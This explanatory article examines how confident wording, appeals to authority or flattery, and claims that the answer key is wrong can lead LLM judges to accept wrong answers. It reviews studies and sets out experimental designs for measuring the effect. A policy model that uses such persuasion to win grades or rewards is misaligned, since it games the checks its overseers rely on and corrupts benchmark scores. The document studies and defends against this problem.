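# Confident Wrong Answers and Persuasive Reasoning before LLM Judges That Hold a Reference Answer

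## What a judge with a reference answer is asked to do

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades another model's responses. Its prompt often contains a question, the other model's response and a reference answer that someone has marked as correct. The judge then returns a verdict, usually "correct" or "incorrect". Developers use these verdicts to score models on benchmarks and to train new ones, at volumes too large for human graders.

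A judge with the reference answer in its prompt should have little to do beyond checking whether the response matches it. But the response usually also includes paragraphs of reasoning, which may be fluent, appeal to some authority, or even claim that the reference answer is wrong. If such text can persuade the judge to accept a wrong answer, then benchmark scores and training rewards partly measure how convincing a model is.

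### The parts of the task

The question is q, the reference answer is r, and the candidate, meaning the whole response being graded, is c. The candidate contains a final answer and usually a rationale, the reasoning that accompanies it. The judge is a function J(q, r, c) that returns 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". A verifier is any judge or program that returns a binary verdict of this kind. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such judges, separates reference-based judging, which uses all three inputs, from reference-free judging, which uses only q and c.

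A verifier can mark a wrong final answer correct (a false acceptance) or a correct one wrong (a false rejection). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, defines the false-positive rate as the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, given that the answer is wrong. Some papers instead divide false acceptances by all answers, including correct ones, and get a smaller number.

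In benchmark scoring, the verdicts simply go into an average, so one false acceptance among 500 questions adds 0.2 points to a score. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards puts the verdict to a different use. The model in training (the policy) writes several candidates for each question, the verifier's 1 or 0 serves as the reward, and the algorithm makes rewarded candidates more probable. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common algorithm for this, the push that candidate i receives depends on how its reward R compares with the rest of its group:

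A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

If the policy writes eight wrong candidates and the judge accepts one, the mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the accepted candidate gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. If the judge had rejected all eight, the policy would have learned nothing from the group. The single false acceptance therefore determines what the policy learns from that question, and whatever feature of the text led the judge to accept the candidate becomes more common.

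### Why exact matching gave way to model judges

When the answer is a letter or a whole number, a program can extract the final answer, tidy it and check it against r. But correct answers can take many forms. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), the key gives a probability as 448/15625, and an exact-match checker rejects the equal value 0.028672. *TinyV* (2025) catalogues such rejections, including those of answers that differ from the key only by some spaces or by a plus sign before an infinity symbol.

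*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often three widely used rule-based checkers make mistakes in mathematics. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct. But they rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, and they did worse on harder datasets and on the output of stronger models. The paper also points out that handwritten rules have trouble matching equivalent answers such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

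Pattern matching can also distort benchmark scores. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the labels of a language model that held the reference, using 36 models' answers to 15 sets of questions. Human annotators agreed with those labels 97.5% of the time. Under pattern matching, one 32-billion-parameter model lost about 24 points of accuracy on multiple-choice questions and fell about 18 places in the ranking, largely because of how it phrased its answers.

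So developers replaced the string comparison with a language model, knowing that this had a drawback. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a training process that used rules wherever they could check an answer, because rules resist manipulation, and a reward model for free-form answers. The reward model compared a response with the reference answer where there was one, and worked without one on tasks such as creative writing.

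Yan and colleagues tested twelve judges with and without a reference answer on 2,000 human-labelled responses, half of them right and half wrong. Eleven of the judges were less accurate without the reference, by between 5.6 and 19 points. Qwen3-32B, an open model, was correct 95.8% of the time with the reference and 78.9% without it. The twelfth judge, a very small model, scored below chance either way. A standard rule-based checker scored 67% on the same set.

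Gupta and Joshi conclude that rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while model-based verifiers tend to err by accepting wrong ones, with exceptions. In one of their examples, from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, a rule-based checker made 52 false rejections and no false acceptances on 500 mathematics problems, whereas an LLM judge made 81 false rejections and 168 false acceptances. The survey lists this judge among verifiers that compare a response with a reference, so it presumably had one. The 168 false acceptances are usually reported as 33.6%, which is their share of all 500 answers, but the false-positive rate is their share of the wrong answers only. Since the judge rejected 81 correct answers, at most 419 were wrong, so the false-positive rate was at least 40%.

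### How much of the candidate the judge reads

A string comparison never uses the rationale in a response, but a model judge may, depending on its prompt. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), the judge receives the question, the reference, a list of acceptable aliases and only the extracted answer from the response. The evaluator in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) may receive longer answers that include an explanation, and is instructed to attend to whether the conclusion matches a reference. For mathematics problems whose key is a free-form description, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) gives its judge the full response, the extracted answer and the reference. The prompt in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) supplies the reference only as additional context and has the judge evaluate the entire response, which gives the judge some licence to credit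 good reasoning.

The rationale should not always be cut away, because finding the final answer itself requires reading the response. Llama-3 70B, one of the models that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested, failed to put its answer in the requested format on more than 60% of open-form mathematics questions. A parser that falls back on the last number in the text will read "240 oysters in 2 hours" as 2. The words around an answer can help identify it, and a judge that cannot see them will make other kinds of mistakes.

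Many systems compromise by running the program first and consulting the judge only when the program finds no match. Huang and colleagues built their hybrid verifier this way, and on a fixed set of answers it recovered about 3 points of recall while keeping precision above 98%. This reduces calls to the judge but gives little protection against persuasion. The program almost never accepts a wrong answer, so nearly all wrong answers go on to the judge, along with their rationales if the prompt includes them. The whole system's false-positive rate is therefore roughly that of the judge alone.

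### Thirty-one pictures

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, reports a simple wrong answer to a problem from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. How many did they draw altogether? The candidate answer, written by a small model midway through training, correctly gives Peter 8 pictures and Quincy 28 and sets out the sum 5 + 8 + 28, but then gives the total as 31 instead of 41.

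The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, accepted this solution with a score of 0.82. Scores range from 0 to 1 and reflect how strongly the model favours "Yes" over "No" as its reply. The judge saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and it had to reply without first working through the problem. Such acceptances became more frequent as Wang's training runs went on.

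The mistake is easy to understand when the judge has no reference. The judge has to check every line, and the only wrong one contains a sum that looks like the others. Wang describes such a judge as scoring plausibility rather than correctness.

Suppose the prompt had also contained the reference answer r, "41". The judge should then return 1 exactly when the candidate's final answer, a(c), is equivalent to r as an answer to q. The judge still needs the question to decide which units and how much rounding are acceptable, but it needs the rationale only to locate a(c). Once the judge has found "31", the correct steps that led to 8 and 28 should not affect the verdict, and the judge does not need to be able to add.

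This takes final-answer correctness as the standard, but a designer could choose another. Gupta and Joshi observe that if the designer wants to reward valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps becomes a false positive. The pictures solution is nearly the reverse, with sound reasoning and a wrong result. A teacher might well give it three marks out of four, but a verifier that returns only 1 or 0 for the final answer should return 0.

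Wang did not run the item with the reference in the prompt, so we don't know how that judge would have behaved. The large gains that Yan and colleagues measured suggest that it would likely have rejected the answer. But those gains are averages over ordinary responses, so a judge with a reference could still accept particular wrong answers.

### Three routes to a false acceptance

A judge that holds the reference answer "41" could still mark an answer of 31 correct. This could happen in at least three ways.

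**The wording makes the judge lenient.** The solution's tidy layout and confident tone make the judge require less agreement with the reference before accepting the answer. The judge may skip the comparison, or notice the mismatch and accept the answer as close enough. Its view of which answer is right does not change. One would expect such a judge to accept more correct answers in unusual formats as well as more wrong answers.

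**The judge grades by its own answer instead of the reference.** A language model has parametric knowledge, meaning what it would answer from its training if the prompt supplied no reference. If the judge's own attempt at the sum comes out at 31, that conflicts with the reference, and the judge may grade by its own answer. The score of 0.82 suggests that this judge could be at risk, since it already favoured the wrong total when it had no reference. A bare "31" might be accepted as easily as one with a persuasive rationale, though a rationale can still contribute by leading the judge through the same faulty addition.

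**The candidate persuades the judge that the reference is wrong.** The response might argue that the key contains a misprint or rests on a misreading of the problem. The judge then notices that 31 and 41 differ but sides with the candidate. Even a judge applying a strict standard can make this error, because it is no longer grading against the reference.

An appeal to authority could work by more than one of these mechanisms. The claim that an expert has confirmed the answer may only make the judge more lenient, or it may act as testimony against the key. One cannot tell from a single verdict which happened. The mechanism still matters in practice, because deleting the rationale from the prompt would block both the lenient reading and the argument against the key but would not affect a judge that prefers its own arithmetic.

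All three differ from an honest equivalence error, in which the judge accepts the reference and reads the final answer correctly but misjudges whether the two are equivalent. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026), in *AutoVerifier*, a system for reference-based verification, collect cases where equivalence is hard to judge. A torque of 6.79 matches a key of 6.79 Nm if the question has already fixed the unit, but otherwise it may not. The expression 1 + 3.14 does not equal 1 + π in an exact computation, but it can be acceptable in an applied problem that expects a rounded value. Programs also make such errors, without any prose to mislead them. Gupta and Joshi mention a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. The judges that Yan and colleagues examined often erred the other way, for instance by rejecting a set of values listed in a different order from the key.

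An equivalence error depends on the question and the two answers, so it should persist whatever rationale surrounds them. This gives a rough way to distinguish it from the effects of wording and argument. The pictures item helps with this distinction because no choice of unit or ordinary rounding turns 31 into 41. If a judge held the reference and still accepted 31, a difficult comparison would not explain the error. Zhao and colleagues describe a similarly clear case, in which the reference answer is "Yes" and the candidate ends with "No" after a longer explanation. For this pattern, they wrote code that extracts and compares only the two final labels.

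### When the reference is faulty

So far, "wrong" has meant "does not match a correct reference". In practice, the experimenter usually knows only that the answer does not match the reference, and assumes that the reference is correct. If the key to the pictures problem had listed 31 by mistake, the experimenter would count a candidate's answer of 41 as wrong and record a false acceptance for a judge that accepted it, while a judge that followed the key without thinking would be scored as correct.

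When the reference answer is wrong, a judge is right to trust its own arithmetic instead, or to accept a sound argument that the reference is mistaken. Counting false acceptances won't distinguish this judge from a gullible one unless somebody has checked the reference answers.

This issue does occur in real data. Wang individually read 220 accepted "wrong" answers and found that four followed a plain reading of the problem and conflicted only with the reference. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 80 cases in which their finished verifier still disagreed with the benchmark labels, and attributed 53 to annotation problems or ambiguity and 27 to the verifier.

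## How an experiment separates persuasiveness from correctness

To find out how the text accompanying an answer affects a judge's verdict, an experimenter has to keep the answer the same and change the text. Most of the wrong answers a judge accepts could come with long, confident rationales even if the rationales didn't persuade it. Models may write more on hard questions, where the judge also makes more mistakes, and a wrong answer with careful working behind it may be closer to the reference than a guess is.

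### Several versions of one answer

In a within-item design, each item consists of a question, a final answer and a label that records whether the answer is correct. The experimenter writes several versions of the candidate that differ only in the accompanying text, then shows each version to the same judge in a separate prompt. For the pictures problem, every version would give 31 as the total and carry the label "wrong". If the judge rejects the bare 31 but reliably accepts 31 with a rationale, the question's difficulty cannot explain the change, because the question was the same both times. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this design for JUPE, a benchmark of questions about images in which the judge has no reference answer.

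The baseline is how often the judge accepts the wrong answer when it is given without a rationale. These acceptances have other causes, such as the judge solving the problem wrongly itself. Adding a rationale makes the prompt longer, makes the candidate look more like a finished solution, and gives reasons for this particular answer. Further controls help separate these effects.

An empty rationale has the length and tone of an explanation but contains nothing specific to the question. If it raises acceptance as much as a real rationale does, the judge is responding to the mere presence of text. Cai and colleagues used a separate language model to measure how strongly each text supported its answer. The average probability of support was 0.002 for their empty rationale and between 0.49 and 0.70 for the real ones. However, the empty text also had a higher reading grade level (about 17, against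 10 or 11), so it differed in style as well as content.

A rationale borrowed from another item is fluent and specific, but it concerns a different question. In the same test, it supported the answer with a probability of only 0.03. This control is useful but not neutral, because a judge that notices the mismatch has a new reason to reject the answer. If the judge accepts more answers with the real rationale than with the borrowed one, part of the gap may come from the borrowed rationale lowering acceptance.

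Correct answers need the same treatment. A rationale might lead the judge to accept more answers, both right and wrong, or it might help the judge recognise right answers without doing harm on wrong ones. An experiment that uses only wrong answers cannot distinguish these two effects.

### Rejection rates, discriminability and the criterion

Two rates summarize the results. The correct rejection rate (CRR) is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, so the false-positive rate is 1 − CRR. The incorrect rejection rate (IRR) is the share of right answers that the judge rejects.

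Some studies instead report a flip rate, the share of rejected wrong answers that the judge accepts once a rationale is added. Cai and colleagues object that this rate depends too much on the baseline. A judge that rejects 80 wrong answers and then accepts 40 of them has the same 50% flip rate as one that rejects four and then accepts two.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human observers, turns the two rates into measures of ability and leniency. It models the judge as placing each candidate somewhere on a scale of evidence for correctness and accepting those above a threshold. Right answers tend to land higher on the scale than wrong ones, with some overlap. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out, discriminability (d') is the distance between the two distributions in units of their spread, and the criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative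 to their midpoint. If H is the share of right answers accepted and F the share of wrong answers accepted, then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so z(0.97) is 1.88 because 97% of a standard normal distribution lies below 1.88. Since H = 1 − IRR, F = 1 − CRR and z(1 − p) = −z(p), the formulas become

d' = z(CRR) − z(IRR)

c = ½ [z(CRR) + z(IRR)]

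A judge with a higher d' is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a judge with a lower c accepts answers more readily. The invented example below shows what these measures add.

| | Answer only | With a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| CRR | 97% | 90% |
| IRR | 4% | 1.5% |
| d' | 3.63 | 3.45 |
| c | 0.07 | −0.44 |
| Accuracy if 90% of candidates are right | 96.1% | 97.7% |
| Accuracy if 50% of candidates are right | 96.5% | 94.3% |

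The rationale more than triples the rate of false acceptances, from 3% to 10%. Yet the judge's accuracy rises in this example whenever more than about 74% of the candidates are right, because the extra right answers it accepts then outnumber the extra wrong ones. A developer who tracked only accuracy would then conclude that rationales improve the judge. According to the signal detection measures, the rationale mostly lowers the judge's threshold for accepting an answer and slightly reduces discriminability.

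A lower c alone does not establish general leniency, so one has to look at d' as well. If CRR fell to 90% while IRR stayed at 4%, c would still fall, to −0.23, but d' would also drop, to 3.03. That pattern would mean that the text makes wrong answers look right without making the judge more generous to right ones.

Even the small fall in d' in the table may not be real. The formulas assume that the evidence for right and wrong answers is equally spread out. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the theory that drops this assumption. As the threshold moves, the plot of z(H) against z(F) is a straight line, with a slope of 1 when the spreads are equal and less than 1 when the evidence for right answers varies more. If the slope is 0.70, both columns of the table lie on the same line, and the rationale has moved only the threshold. Two accept-or-reject rates are not enough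 to determine the slope. Asking the judge for graded confidence helps, because each confidence level acts as another threshold and adds a point to the line.

A judge with a reference may also reject every wrong answer in a small test, and d' then can't be calculated because z(1) is infinite. The usual remedy is a log-linear correction. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates, uses the common form, which adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of trials. The corrected value depends on the size of the test. A judge that makes no mistakes gets a d' of about 5.2 on 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and about 6.1 on 430 of each. Values of d' near the maximum for a test are therefore not comparable between studies of different sizes.

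The criterion can also move towards rejection. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models judge restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, with no reference answer. They kept the recommendation and the reviews fixed and varied an account of the checks that the recommending model had supposedly made. Averaged over the judges, CRR stayed above 99% however detailed the account was. But the most affected judge's IRR rose from 58% with no account to 96% with the most elaborate one, so the added text made it reject nearly everything. The prompt always included a review that exposed the error, which made errors easy to find, so the result is weak evidence about subtle errors. It still shows that one shouldn't assume the direction of the effect.

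The meaning of c's sign also differs between papers. Chen and colleagues treat rejection as the positive response, so a more negative c means a stricter judge. Cai and colleagues treat acceptance as the positive response, as in the formulas above, so a more negative c means a more lenient judge.

### Whether a justification helps the reader

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measure whether a justification helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Their raters were language models with no reference. A rater first judges an answer alone, then judges it in a separate prompt with its justification. The first verdict sorts responses into four cells, according to whether the answer is right or wrong and whether the rater got it right without help. The balanced verifiability score is the rater's average accuracy with the justification over the four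 cells:

v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

The FP cell contains wrong answers that the rater accepted when it saw no justification, and the TN cell contains wrong answers that it rejected. Right answers are in the TP cell if the rater accepted them and in the FN cell if it rejected them. A rater that accepts everything scores 0 on both wrong-answer cells and 1 on both right-answer cells, so its average across the four cells is 0.5, even if 95% of the answers are right.

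Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on five benchmarks. Their main result is that models which answer more accurately do not generally write justifications that make their errors easier to catch, and often do worse. On GSM8K, the small model OLMo2-7B was right 75% of the time and scored 0.76, whereas DeepSeek-V3 was right 96% of the time and scored 0.57. The difference came from wrong answers. When raters had correctly rejected an answer on its own, they still rejected it with its justification 72% of the time for OLMo2-7B and 26% of the time for DeepSeek-V3. There are exceptions, such as Llama4-Maverick on MATH500, where it was right on 90% of the competition problems and also had the highest score of the seven models.

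The comparison between models does not hold the answer fixed, so it can show only a limited amount about the effect of wording. A strong model gets only the hardest questions wrong, and its errors may be subtler in substance as well as better written. The raters could also reason briefly before their first verdict but had to answer immediately when they saw the justification. Some of the drop in rejections may come from that difference rather than from the justification itself.

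The same paper includes rewriting experiments that do keep the final answer, which makes them closer to the within-item design. Rewriting for clearer formatting or simpler language had inconsistent effects, and on GSM8K it lowered the score for all three models tested, by as much as 0.08. Rewrites that pointed out conflicts with the model's other attempts at the problem raised the score on mathematics by 0.02 to 0.08. On factual questions, notes from a stronger model that had checked each claim raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. So the justification became more useful when it carried new information about possible errors.

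A rater that accepts everything and a rater that guesses both get a v_bal of 0.5, so v_bal alone cannot show a change in leniency. The results therefore have to include the four cells alongside the average.

### A design for a judge with a reference

None of these experiments gave the judge a reference. To study one that has it, an experimenter could cross three factors:

- **Reference:** absent, correct, or swapped for a different answer to see whether the judge follows it.
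- **Final answer:** right or wrong.
- **Text:** the answer only, a plain rationale, an assertive rationale, an appeal to authority, or a claim that the reference is mistaken.

This gives 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 versions of each item. In the pictures problem, the swapped reference should be 31, the same as the candidate's wrong total. The table compares a judge that always follows the reference with one that ignores it and does the sum correctly.

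| Reference in the prompt | Final answer | Judge that follows the reference | Judge that relies on its own sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | No reference to follow | Accepts |
| None | 31 | No reference to follow | Rejects |
| 41 | 41 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 41 | 31 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 31 | 41 | Rejects | Accepts |
| 31 | 31 | Accepts | Rejects |

The two judges return identical verdicts when the reference is correct, so good performance there doesn't show that a judge used the reference. Their verdicts differ only when the reference is swapped. If the swapped reference were a third number, such as 51, both judges would reject 31, which would remove half of the contrast between them.

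The right answers also need some variety in form. If they all copied the reference exactly, the judge would almost never reject one, and IRR would stay near zero in all conditions. A judge that had only become more lenient would then look like one that had become worse at telling right from wrong. If the right answers include equivalent forms, such as 0.028672 for a reference of 448/15625, IRR can fall when the judge becomes more lenient.

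Text that disputes the reference makes sense only in the two combinations where the reference and the answer differ: an answer of 31 with a reference of 41, where the objection is false, and an answer of 41 with a reference of 31, where it is true. The other four combinations give the text nothing to dispute, which leaves 26 usable versions. The experimenter also can't calculate d' for this text under a correct reference, because there it never accompanies a right answer. The experimenter can instead compare it with an assertive rationale of about the same length that doesn't mention the reference.

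The true objections are worth including because they help show whether a judge is assessing the argument. It is if it accepts 41 after a sound objection to a faulty key but rejects 31 after an unsound objection to a correct one. A judge that accepts both answers may be yielding to any objection. Whether a deployed judge should overrule its key depends on its instructions, so the experimenter should state in the prompt what the judge should do when the key appears wrong.

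This design can distinguish the three routes to a false acceptance. If wording makes the judge lenient, rationales should lower CRR and IRR together under the correct reference. If the judge grades by its own answer, it should accept 31 even without a rationale, mostly on problems it gets wrong itself, and it should often depart from the swapped reference. If the candidate persuades the judge to reject the reference, CRR should fall much further with the disputing text than with the assertive one. A real judge could show all three patterns on different items. The appeal to authority should vouch only for the answer, because an expert who also criticises the reference would mix the authority text with the disputing text.

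### How many wrong answers the test needs

A judge with a reference should accept few wrong answers, so an experiment needs many wrong answers to detect a change in the false-positive rate. Suppose that rate is 3% for bare answers and 6% for answers with a rationale. Since the same answers appear in both conditions, the required sample size depends on how many verdicts change. If 4% of wrong answers go from rejected to accepted and 1% go the other way, then 5% of pairs change verdict and the false-positive rate rises by 3 percentage points.

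The standard test for paired yes-or-no results is McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs that change. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of pairs it requires as

N = (z_{1−α/2} + z_{1−β})² σ² / δ²

The difference to detect, δ, is 0.03, and the variance of the paired difference, σ², is 0.05 − 0.03² = 0.0491. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists), the z values are 1.96 and 0.84. The experiment therefore needs N = 7.85 × 0.0491 / 0.0009, or about 430 wrong answers. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes 80% power as a common minimum.

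An unpaired experiment, with different answers in the two conditions, would need about 750 answers per condition. Pairing helps less when verdicts are unstable. If the net rise were the same but the verdict changed in 10% of pairs, the paired design would need about 860 pairs. If the rates were 1% and 2%, with the verdict changing in 2% of pairs, it would need about 1,560.

The figure of 430 is for a single comparison. An experiment that compares four kinds of text with the bare answer needs about 610 if it divides the 5% significance level by four to correct for multiple comparisons. The formula also uses a normal approximation, but the expected result is only about 17 new acceptances and four new rejections. An exact test on so few changes has slightly less power.

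Kotawala warns that common calculators make it easy to halve the sample size by mistake. This happens when someone multiplies the per-group sample size for an unpaired test by one minus the correlation between the two sets of scores. In one example, this gives 515 instead of the correct 1,028.

Detecting a change in d' takes more data than detecting a change in false acceptances. With 430 right and 430 wrong answers, the standard error of a change in d' like the one in the invented table is about 0.2, as large as the change itself. The change in c would be clear. If a study of this size finds no clear change in d', a modest loss of discriminability is still possible.

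Repeating each prompt five times raises the number of answers from 430 to 2,150, but this reduces only the noise from the model's varying responses. The noise from having chosen these particular questions remains. The sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the number of questions and the number of samples per question as separate inputs.

### Checking the labels, texts and verdicts

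When false-positive rates are only a few percent, mistakes in the experiment can be as common as the effect being measured, and wrong labels are the most obvious risk. Cai and colleagues used a strong model to remove questions with apparent errors, but some labels remained doubtful. Four people reviewed a sample of 60 items for them, and a majority judged the supplied answer correct for 93% of the 59 usable items. Keeping the label fixed across versions does not correct a wrong answer key, so human reviewers should check at least every item on which the judge's verdict changes, and a sample of the rest.

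The text under study should also not influence the labelling. Cai and colleagues applied fixed rules first and used a language model for the remaining cases. They gave the model only the candidate's final answer and the dataset's answer, so the explanation could not influence the label.

Then someone has to confirm that the added text leaves the final answer unchanged. A model asked to write a rationale for 31 may correct the mistake and end with 41, or it may hedge and mention both. Comparing the extracted final answers across versions catches a changed answer, but a person may need to read the text to find hedging. Length also needs checking. Cai and colleagues asked for 80 to 100 words in all their real explanations, whereas Chen and colleagues used accounts that grew longer as they became more detailed, so they had to analyze length separately.

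Repeated runs show how often the judge changes its verdict on an identical prompt. An experimenter might take wrong answers that the judge rejected once, add a rationale to each and count the new acceptances. Without repeated runs, the experimenter will mistake some ordinary variation for persuasion. Chen and colleagues ran every prompt three times and treated the item, rather than the individual verdict, as the unit of analysis. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) likewise recommends reporting false acceptances and false rejections against trusted labels, with confidence intervals that group all the verdicts on one question.

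Finally, the program that reads the judge's reply can record the opposite verdict. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) used an LLM judge to grade small models that had been pressured to change their answers. In a pilot run, the parser recorded 190 verdicts of "correct", none of "incorrect" and 10 retractions. It searched for "CORRECT" first, and because "INCORRECT" contains that string, it recorded every "incorrect" verdict as "correct". The researchers noticed the error because a model with 1.5 billion parameters had apparently answered every trivia question correctly, and they fixed the parser before the main analysis.

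In a study of persuasion, the same fault would make every judge appear to accept every wrong answer. A subtler fault might affect only some conditions. For example, rationales might lead the judge to write longer replies that the parser can't read. Dropping those replies would change the measured rates, so the experimenter should report how many verdicts were unreadable for each kind of text.

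## Experiments that reword wrong answers when the judge has no reference

The judges in these studies see a question and a candidate but no reference answer, so they have to work out themselves whether the final answer is right. The experiments therefore measure the effect of wording alone. They don't show what a judge with a reference would do, because that judge could ignore the wording and compare the two answers. They also can't test one of the three routes to a false acceptance, in which the candidate persuades the judge that the reference is wrong.

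### Persuasive sentences in faulty mathematics

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, added persuasive sentences to faulty solutions of mathematics problems. They took up to 100 questions from each of five benchmarks and 40 from a sixth, and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors of arithmetic, logic or notation. They then tried seven kinds of persuasion:

- **Consistency:** the judge has scored similar work highly before.
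- **Majority:** most people agree with the solution.
- **Authority:** an expert has checked it.
- **Flattery:** the judge is perceptive enough to see its merits.
- **Reciprocity:** the author took care and hopes for fair treatment in return.
- **Pity:** the author worked under difficult circumstances.
- **Identity:** approving such reasoning is part of the judge's role.

Fourteen models scored the solutions from 0 to 5. The paper counts successes for four of them (Qwen2.5 14B and 72B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) on the six benchmarks, which gives 24 cases for each kind of persuasion. A case is a success if the average score rises at all. The last column below shows the mean of the published score changes over all 24 cases, including those where the score fell.

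| Kind of persuasion | Successes out of 24 | Average rise in the successful cases | Average change in all 24 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | 23 | 2.34% | +2.2% |
| Consistency | 22 | 3.55% | +3.2% |
| Identity | 20 | 2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority | 18 | 2.49% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | 16 | 1.21% | +0.4% |
| Majority | 11 | 1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | 7 | 0.89% | −1.0% |

Any rise in score counts as a success, so a sentence that only added noise would succeed in about 12 of the 24 cases. The majority appeal did no better than that, and pity did worse. If the cases were independent, noise would produce 18 or more successes about 1% of the time, and 22 or more about 2 times in 100,000. But the four judges scored the same solutions, so the cases are not independent, and the authority appeal's 18 successes are weaker evidence than they appear. Consistency and reciprocity probably did raise scores.

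Averaging only the successful cases makes even a useless technique look effective. By this measure, the majority appeal raised scores by 1.41% on average, although it lowered them overall. The figure for authority depends heavily on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave higher scores on all six benchmarks, by 3.3% to 6.2%. GPT-4o gave lower scores on five of the six. Without GPT-3.5 Turbo, the average change is only about +0.4%.

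Hwang and colleagues conclude that all 14 judges are vulnerable, and every judge did give some higher scores. But GPT-4o gave higher scores in only 14 of its 42 cases (seven kinds of persuasion on six benchmarks), and GPT-4o mini did so in 11, so persuasion lowered these two judges' scores more often than it raised them. At the other extreme, the authority appeal raised the average score given by Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, from 3.07 to 4.69 on the 40 competition problems. On the other five benchmarks, its scores rose by only 3% to 5%.

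A small change in score also doesn't necessarily change the verdict. A rise of 3.55% on a score of 3.5 is about 0.12 points. The average would rise by about that much whether every solution gained 0.12 points or one in eight gained a full point, but only the second would carry many solutions past a pass mark.

The starting scores are arguably more worrying than the increases from persuasion. Without persuasion, the four judges gave the faulty solutions average scores of 2.58 to 4.40 out of 5. Some of this may be legitimate partial credit, because the prompt asked for a single score covering clarity and completeness as well as correctness. The human reviewers checked that the reasoning was coherent and that a reader could trace how it led to the answer, but they did not confirm that every final answer was wrong. An error in notation, for example, can leave the final answer correct.

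In one of the experiments, Qwen2.5 14B was asked to choose between two solutions, A and B, to each of 100 problems, with persuasion only in A. The consistency appeal raised A's share of wins from 36% to 42%, and the authority appeal raised it to 41%. B's share fell from 41% to 40.5% and 40%, respectively, so nearly all of A's net gain came from ties.

The study has no neutral control, such as an added sentence of similar length that makes no appeal. The majority and pity appeals partly serve as one, because they also lengthened the solutions but did not raise scores on average. Length alone therefore probably doesn't explain the effects of the consistency and reciprocity appeals.

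### Ordinary explanations

The JUPE benchmark of Cai and colleagues includes the right answers and the control texts that the mathematics study lacks. Its 14 multimodal judges, which accept images as well as text, assess answers to questions about medical images, charts and pictures that models often misdescribe. The main set has 180 questions, with 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. Another 70 easy questions have deliberately wrong answers, for a total of 250 questions.

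A "plain" explanation in JUPE is a justification that a model wrote after the answer was set. A "chain-of-thought" explanation is the reasoning the model produced together with its answer. A persuasive explanation rewrites that reasoning using one of 41 persuasion techniques. The table gives averages over the 14 judges on the main set.

| Text with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in c | Change in d' |
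|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive explanation | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Empty explanation | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Explanation from another item | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

Judges rejected fewer wrong answers when given supporting text. The rejection rate fell by 12.7 percentage points with a plain explanation, 13.8 with a chain of thought and 12.5 with deliberate persuasion. Cai and colleagues use the term *plausibility capture* for this effect, in which coherent supporting text lowers the judge's threshold for accepting an answer. The judges also rejected fewer right answers, so accuracy fell by less than two points. Their threshold for acceptance (the criterion c) clearly shifted. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong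 ones (discriminability, d') showed no clear change, but the confidence intervals extend from −0.16 to +0.31, so a modest change remains possible.

Some of these verdicts would have changed anyway. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", it later accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time with a plausible explanation and 10% of the time with an empty one. If roughly 10% of verdicts would change without a plausible explanation, the explanations account for most of the changes.

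The empty explanation moved the criterion slightly towards rejection, so the mere presence of explanatory text does not produce the effect. The explanation from another item moved all 14 judges towards rejection, as expected if the judges noticed the mismatch.

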